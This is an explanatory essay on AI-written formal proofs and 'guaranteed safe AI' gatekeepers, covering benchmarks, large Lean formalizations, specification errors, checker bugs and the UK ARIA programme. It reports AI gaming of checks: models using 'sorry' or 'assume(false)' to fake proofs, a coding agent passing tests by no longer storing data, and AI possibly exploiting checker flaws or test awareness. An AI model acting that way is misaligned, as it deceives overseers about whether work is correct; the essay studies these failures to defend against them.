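A direct proof by induction gets stuck, because the first column may produce a carry and the specification doesn't mention carries. The model has to think of a more general claim:

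value(addc(u, v, c)) = value(u) + value(v) + c.

If both lists are empty, the result is [c], whose value is c. Otherwise, assume the claim for the shorter lists. The value of the result is then

(s mod 2) + 2 × (value(rest of u) + value(rest of v) + s div 2).

Since (s mod 2) + 2 × (s div 2) = s, and s = x + y + c, this equals value(u) + value(v) + c. Setting c = 0 gives the equation in the specification. The result also contains only 0s and 1s, because s is at most 3, so the carry is at most 1.

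Finding the general claim takes some insight, but checking it is routine algebra. Suppose the model's program dropped the last carry and returned an empty list when both inputs were empty. It would compute 1 + 1 = 0. The first case of the proof would require 0 = c, which is false when c = 1, so the checker would reject the proof.

A model can also try to get around the checker. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and in Verus, a verifier for Rust, the line "assume(false)" makes everything after it provable. Bursuc and colleagues check for such tricks and prevent the model from replacing the requirement with one that is always true. *GenDB-V* (2026), a system in which agents write database software, lets the agents write only the code and helper proofs that a fixed entry point uses, so they cannot weaken the requirement or add assumptions about the input. It also verifies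 and compiles the code in a single pass, so the program that runs is the one it checked.

Agents exploit gaps in tests when passing the tests is all they have to do. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed all the tests. A specification requiring the database to return what users had stored would have ruled this out.

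### How much models can prove

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models in September 2025. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after a failed attempt.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The binary addition task belongs to a harder set of 62 tasks about large numbers. With ten attempts each, the nine models together solved 30 of these in Dafny, 8 in Lean and 3 in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus was difficult partly because its proofs must handle overflow in machine arithmetic. Models did much better when they were given the program and only had to complete its proof. On one such set in Dafny, the best model's score rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent.

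Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how, a year later, dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2. The agents took 11 days and produced about six billion tokens of output. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

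Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports an even larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's staff and dozens of agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, but 34 departures from it were more serious.

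Both projects could follow an existing human-written proof, which is rarely possible for a new program. They still show that large formal proofs now take far less labour. Individuals can afford this work too. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes).

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project is better evidence about software. They verified xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code that people had written without verification in mind. In 102 days, they and their agents produced 1.6 million lines of proof and found 11 bugs in the kernel. The correctness proof of seL4, a kernel of similar size, took 20.5 person-years. The two proofs cover different properties, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in effort is too large for that alone to explain. Kaashoek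 and Zeldovich still had to plan the method in detail and write prompts about three times as long as their paper.

Other projects have applied AI-written proofs to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically turned existing random tests into specifications, and Claude proved that the programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes and found hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes over three million lines of Lean proof for the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. Parallel coding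 agents also helped move a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks (*CompCert4Lean*, 2026).

The number of lines is a poor measure of what these projects achieved. The xv6 proof has about 180 lines for each machine instruction and the library proofs have about 33, but the difference mostly reflects what each team wanted to prove and how wordy the agents were.

### Did the model prove the right thing?

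The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and a tool confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's main mathematics library. The classification theorem is harder to check this way because its statement depends on definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 individual groups. Most software has no agreed statement to compare with.

Even an impressive theorem about an AI-written program can leave out something users need. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any input below one gigabyte. A program that never changed the file would also satisfy this theorem. The lean-zip proofs also cover the compression format, which rules out such a program. The main theorem about the xv6 kernel is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only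 "hello world" or certain error messages. A kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich recommend running the system to check that it prints.

The risk is greater when a model also writes the specification. Bursuc and colleagues examined a random sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent poor translations of the originals. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects results from several other studies. In one, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of all its statements as well formed, but only 60.5 percent of all its statements were both well formed and faithful to the original.

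Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to formalise the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model formalised the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true, which makes the false step provable.

A model can also describe the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it returned more or less the specification from the appendix of the paper that introduced the method. This passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the benchmark that included this test, specifications from leading models scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on matching the real system. Having another model review the specifications helps, but in a study of specifications for Verus, such reviewers missed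 a quarter of the faulty ones.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into the prover's language with a fixed, validated program instead of a language model. Engineers can also run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Both methods help show that the proof is about the right program, but people still have to decide what the program should do. Anthropic was probably able to cover 123 libraries because, like Astrée's developers, it chose requirements that apply to almost any program.

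### Bugs in what the proof relies on

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Claude attacked the code with the proofs and documentation removed, and was not told that the code had been verified. In more than 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere, one of them in the unverified part that reads archive headers.

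The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated n + 24 bytes of memory. If a malicious file listed a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program tried to read an enormous amount of data into those 23 bytes. The absolute-value program failed for the same reason.

The xv6 proof avoids some of these problems. It applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It still depends on the proof checker and on a mathematical model of the processor, memory and devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and fixed a bug in the standard model of the processor.

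The checker can have bugs too. Release notes from Lean (2026) report that in July its developers fixed a kernel flaw that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. Ramana Kumar discovered the flaw and used it to make a fake proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a sequence of numbers. A common safeguard is to run a second checker written by different people. But according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the fake proof also passed a week-old version of the main alternative checker, because that version had an unrelated bug.

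An honest mathematician would hardly ever trigger a flaw like this by accident. But an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find one, so checkers need to withstand deliberate attack. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that people and AI systems who read Kumar's proof could see the trick, but its author has wagered that within a year a false proof will survive such reading. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises running some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Flaws in checkers seem manageable, since a checker is tiny compared with a language model and people can fix its bugs once they find them.

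### Outputs with no theorem to prove

We can verify what an AI system writes when there is a formal standard for a correct output. Programs, mathematical proofs and the verdicts of a neural network verifier such as Vibecheck can all have such a standard.

Advice usually has no such standard. If someone asks whether to accept a job, a good answer depends on what the person wants and what will happen later, and no formula captures either. A persuasive letter can contain only true sentences and still mislead by what it leaves out. A money transfer can follow every written rule and still help a fraudster.

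Verified code can also do harm. If a criminal asks for a program that encrypts every file on a computer, a model could supply one with a flawless proof of correctness. The proof is also little evidence about the model's other outputs, since a model that writes verified code could still give dangerous medical advice.

### Certificates around a language model

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tries to extend the approach to systems that answer questions or take actions. The method turns parts of the model's output into structured data, such as a list of claims or a proposed command. Lean then checks the calculations and rules that use this data, but the method doesn't attempt to prove that an answer is true.

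Suppose an answer about a medicine makes 20 equally important claims. The sources support 19 of them, but the drug's label contradicts the other, which says the patient's kidney function is good enough to take the drug. A score that counts only support would be 95 percent, and the answer might be sent. Koomullil's system adds up the contradicted claims separately and blocks the answer if their share is above a limit. With a limit of 2 percent, it would block this answer because 5 percent of the claims are contradicted. A proof in Lean establishes that the system always blocks an answer when the contradicted share is above the limit.

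The proof assumes that someone or something, typically another learned system, has correctly split the answer into claims and matched each one with the evidence. If that system misreads the label, the certificate is still valid but the patient gets bad advice. Koomullil lists each such assumption in the certificate, which makes the assumptions easier to find. But an ordinary program could do the same addition, so the Lean proof itself contributes fairly little. The method also misses errors in the sources.

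Koomullil tested this on a public set of questions, after inserting contradictions. The system caught all the contradictions and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of acceptable answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6 percent of acceptable answers to catch every contradiction. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses after earlier versions of the test, so the result would be more convincing if someone repeated it on new data.

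Another certificate concerns rephrasing. A document search system first turns a question into a list of numbers, and a small change in wording can move those numbers enough to change the search results. The certificate is useful only if edits that change the meaning move the numbers further than edits that don't. This held for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 percent of short, deliberately difficult questions.

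For systems with several stages, Koomullil combines the limits into one. Let a stage's margin m be the largest change in its input that leaves its decision the same, and its gain g the most it can magnify a change. If the first stage has a margin of 0.3 and a gain of 2, and the second has a margin of 0.4, then the whole system tolerates a change of

min(0.3, 0.4/2) = 0.2.

The most promising certificate is for agents that act on a computer. The model only proposes a command, and a small checked program applies rules to decide whether to carry it out. For example, the rules might allow the model to delete files only inside a certain folder. In tests on a file system, the program blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no harmless ones. Koomullil had hoped to block at least 95 percent of the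 unsafe actions. The rules did not cover the ones that got through, and the logs showed which rules needed extending. Rules for deleting files are much easier to write than a rule for whether an agent should send a particular email.

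## Could advanced AI be given a safety guarantee?

In Koomullil's file-system tests, an untrusted model proposed commands and a small checked program decided which ones to carry out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar gate between the world and much more powerful AI systems, including ones more intelligent than people. Its 17 authors include Jeannette Wing, Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, who co-created Reluplex.

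They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in such systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends.

### A gate with three parts

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

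Suppose an AI system controls the chlorine in a town's water tank. According to the world model, the water loses between 5 and 20 percent of its chlorine every hour. The specification requires the level to stay between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre. The level is now 1, and the AI proposes to add 0.1 every hour. If the level is c, then an hour later it is at least 0.8c + 0.1 and at most 0.95c + 0.1. If c is between 0.5 and 2, so are both of these bounds. The level therefore never leaves that range, and the verifier approves the plan.

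This proof is about the plan, so the AI that suggested the plan could be a network far too large to verify. The world model doesn't have to give the exact loss, since the proof works for any loss between 5 and 20 percent an hour, but the actual loss must stay within that range for the guarantee to apply. If a heat wave raises the loss to 60 percent an hour, the level sinks towards 0.17 and breaks the specification, even though the proof contains no mistake.

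Engineers could widen the range to cover heat waves, say to any loss between 0 and 60 percent. But if no chlorine is lost, the level reaches 4 after 30 hours and keeps rising, so the verifier would reject the plan. A world model with a wider range is more likely to be true, but fewer plans can pass verification.

### How rigorous each part could be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The world model has six levels:

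| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates cause-and-effect models, which people test against known scientific ones |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they follow soundly from the laws of physics |
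| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The chlorine model would be at level 3 if experts had checked it. Level 4 would take an immense amount of computation, as Dalrymple and colleagues admit. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

At the lower levels the model is learned, and a learned model can be accurate on average but wrong when it matters. For example, a chlorine model that is right on 364 days of the year may be wrong on the day of a heat wave. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a simpler symbolic model alongside the learned one, which a verifier can analyze. It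 cites research in which the error of such a simplification could be measured. Such measurements have to come from data, so they would probably reveal little about situations the agent has never encountered.

The specification has eight levels:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which an AI system interprets |
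| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Rules that AI systems assemble from parts, with every part audited by people |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context |

The chlorine limits are at level 3, but "Never give harmful advice" would need at least level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure tends to stop being good once somebody optimises for it. A rough definition of harm may work well until a capable AI searches for plans that count as harmless under it.

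The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, from 0 to 10. The first few above zero are forms of testing, from improvised tests to automated attacks that use the system's internal values. At level 6, the verifier would try every possible input if it ran forever, which guarantees little in practice, as Dijkstra's multiplier showed. At level 8, the verifier can measure at any moment how much it has left unchecked. Level 9 gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is never below the true probability, and a proof that failure is impossible also qualifies. Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read.

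Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They think level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people only need to understand the small program that checks it. But a high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level for another, so even a perfect proof about a simulator that nobody can inspect is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

### A stronger claim: the only path

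Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further in *Provably safe systems*, although both later co-authored the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. They argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. In a talk the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that "provable" should mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

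Their plan builds proof requirements into hardware as well as software. Suppose terrorists want to use an AGI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. The design program would produce only things that are provably safe for humans, graphics processors would not run uncertified AI programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need their own proof before operating. A worldwide industry standard would require such hardware.

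They also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally be ordinary code with a proof, rather than neural networks. A network would do the learning, and AI tools would then convert what it had learned into that code. In Tegmark's example, a network learned to add binary numbers, an automated tool turned it into a Python program, and Dafny proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. Addition is an easy case, because its specification fits on one line. A program extracted from a pedestrian detector might be as hard to read as the network, and it would still lack a specification.

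In a second talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code as they become more intelligent. The 2023 paper had concluded from the same idea that AI might be able to do this only after reaching AGI, which some researchers think would be too late.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that formal proof is the only path to safe AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may find.

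This is correct for a finite machine with an exact description, since checking all its states would amount to a proof. But the proof may be too long for anyone to find, even for a network with a few hundred ReLUs. A system may therefore be safe even though nobody can prove it, and an unsafe system may have a flaw that no attacker could find. The theorem also doesn't apply to a laboratory until somebody has written an exact description of it.

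Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less, accepting probability bounds as well as absolute proofs, learned world models as well as physical laws, and neural networks that stay in use but whose outputs must pass a check. They also want other safety methods used alongside their own.

### Do proofs reach the physical world?

Andrew Dickson, who has criticised both papers, bases his argument on the fact that a proof is about symbols. Engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about a fifth of a Mars mission's risk. Fetzer made a similar point about computers in 1988, and Dickson extends it to everything a computer controls.

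Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but says the model doesn't have to be precise as long as it is sound, meaning that it leaves out nothing that can really happen. The chlorine range is sound if the loss always stays inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is an advantage over a test report, but the assumptions may still be false, and the word "guaranteed" makes them easy to forget.

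Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the demand for provably safe DNA to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

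The replies narrow the question. Ammann points out that a virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone. One could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse to make any virus that might get in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would not catch a bacterium that produces a toxin or a disease that kills crops.

Omohundro's version is narrower still. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else, so the proof would need no biology. That seems achievable, but the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and somebody might join permitted fragments into a forbidden one. The 2023 paper made the broader claim that design programs would produce only what was "provably safe for humans", and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds were attacking that claim.

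Dalrymple and colleagues list other narrow properties, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that an AI chip works only in certain places or for a limited time. Proving such properties doesn't require examining the AI's intentions. However clever an AI is, it can't misuse a DNA synthesiser that it has no way to operate. The proof must also cover the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their chips.

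### Missing data and late help

Even a good model needs data about the present state of the world, and Dickson doubts that anyone could collect it. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replies that complete data is necessary only for exact predictions. The chlorine proof works for any starting level between 0.5 and 2, so a rough measurement is enough. This reply holds when uncertainty stays within bounds. If a small uncertainty doubled every hour, it would be almost 17 million times as large after a day, and a cautious model would soon include nearly every possible outcome. Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood fields where chaotic behaviour does not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

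Dalrymple and colleagues also give a bolder answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if such an AI can exist, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because people may be unable to read the AI's own model, and the AI can adjust its plan as it goes. The AI also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could happen under the approved plans.

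Dickson also objects that AI will not help in time. AI may get better at finding proofs, but building models and writing specifications is harder, and AI that can do that work may already be dangerous. Ammann expects useful help earlier, from narrow AI assistants that suggest parts of a model or look for counterexamples while people check the results.

AI agents have since written long proofs, which supports Ammann's view. Dickson still has a point about models and specifications, because AI-written specifications often fail to match the real program. A power grid or a human cell is much harder to describe than a program.

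### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, and likes formal verification, but objects in the talk to overclaiming. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify, and that a proof that treats the model's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant. Researchers who verify the outputs against a world model instead have "just moved" the problem "around a bit", because they must now show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend that time directly on what could go wrong and why.

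Ammann largely agrees that the weights are intractable, and says that is why the guarantees concern the world model instead. This can help if the world model is easier to analyze. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Checking a move against the rules is therefore easier than understanding why the program chose it, and the same is true of water tanks.

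Proving that a chatbot's reply will do no harm requires a model of how people react to it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could make such a model both accurate and readable, and say that it would itself be an AGI. They suggest allowing for every way that people might behave, but then the verifier can approve nothing, which is also the problem with such a model in traffic. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers and talks suggest. Still, critics can fairly object when advocates cite the dangers of general AI to show that guarantees are urgent, but cite power grids to show that they are feasible.

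Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people will give up general AI systems for verified software. Ordinary programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best. Building "tool AI", which only answers questions, does not help much either, since a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and feeding each answer to a robot.

The first point is a problem mainly for Tegmark and Omohundro, because Dalrymple and colleagues keep the network. Omohundro replies to the second that the gatekeeper provides the protection by checking each action before it can affect the world, whoever or whatever proposed it. In Omohundro's view, Hatfield-Dodds also has the argument backwards. Formal methods do not make safety easy, but a complex system with no proof of safety is very likely to have flaws, and powerful AI will probably find them. Omohundro acknowledges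 that even small models that run on a phone may become dangerous, so controlling the large data centres would not be enough. Gatekeepers would then be needed at the laboratories and power stations.

### An error budget

Some of this dispute comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the chance of harm is at most one in a million. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

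Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(harm, and the model is right) + Pr(the model is wrong) ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or about 1 percent. A proof a thousand times as strong would leave the total at about 1 percent, while halving the chance of a faulty model would nearly halve it.

The proof is still useful. If unchecked plans caused harm 10 percent of the time even in a world that matched the model, the total risk of harm could be as high as 11 percent, and the proof would reduce that upper limit to 1 percent. The 1 percent assumes that every model error leads to harm. If only one in ten did, the risk would be about 0.1 percent. A monitor that caught most errors in time and switched to a backup controller would lower it further.

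Time works in the other direction. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula in a footnote: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that a verifier has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the chance of an unsafe decision (ε) is one in 10,000 and the system makes one decision every hour, the chance that it stays safe is 99.8 percent for a day but only 42 percent for a year. One proposal is to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before it continues. Each guarantee is then stronger because it covers less time, but the risk still adds up over successive periods.

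Gaps in the world model are more dangerous if the AI is hostile. Suppose each approved plan has a 1 percent chance of causing harm because of such a gap, and the AI can choose among 1,000 plans. If the gaps are independent, the chance that at least one plan is harmful is over 99.99 percent, and an AI whose knowledge of the world is more accurate than the model could pick that one. To address a related worry, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. For example, one might ask for the cheapest safe plan, with a fixed rule for ties. The AI could then only give the right answer or refuse, which gives it one bit of influence instead of the roughly ten bits it has when choosing freely among 1,000 plans. That answer could still be harmful because of a gap in the model, but the AI would not have chosen it for that reason. Proving that no cheaper safe plan exists may be much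 harder than proving that a plan is safe.

The 1 percent figure also needs evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 percent chance of covering the distance without a failure. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Similarly, people can justify a low estimate of a world model's chance of error only after many observations under conditions that stay much the same. The largest term in the budget therefore depends on the kind of evidence that the guarantee was supposed to improve on. The term is smallest for software, where the world model may need to cover little more than the processor and the possible inputs.

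### What the UK's programme has built and dropped

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper.

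The programme originally had three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. As of April 2025, nine teams were to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed for its next phase, and put the £18 million into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every new frontier model had been more capable than expected, so ordinary AI development would probably soon supply many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for.

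ARIA also announced on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it will not go ahead with a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end. A gatekeeper cannot protect anyone from an AI system that people can run without it. ARIA explains that the programme had counted on the possibility that dangerous AI would not become openly available, and that fast progress had proved this wrong.

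Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It takes encouragement from HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of which was a crewed helicopter.

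*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes ARIA's new call as £20 million for teams working in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their goals to what AI can do. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 to £3.5 million per team and a deadline of 31 October 2026. By early December, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) presents verified software as a way to reduce the number of openings for attackers, a more modest aim than guaranteeing the safety of advanced AI.

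There are few results so far. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Several of those projects have closed and others continue. A team working on medicine supplies has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains. It is now using the models to develop products with industrial partners. ARIA has not yet announced a finished system that controls something in the physical world with the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues described.

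ARIA said it made the change because AI was progressing quickly, so the retreat from physical applications doesn't prove the critics right about world models. But it postpones the experiment that could have proved them wrong. Dickson had asked how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system in front of them, and Ammann's plan lists that problem as unsolved. Another open question is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which matters because how much help people can safely take from AI depends on its reliability. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
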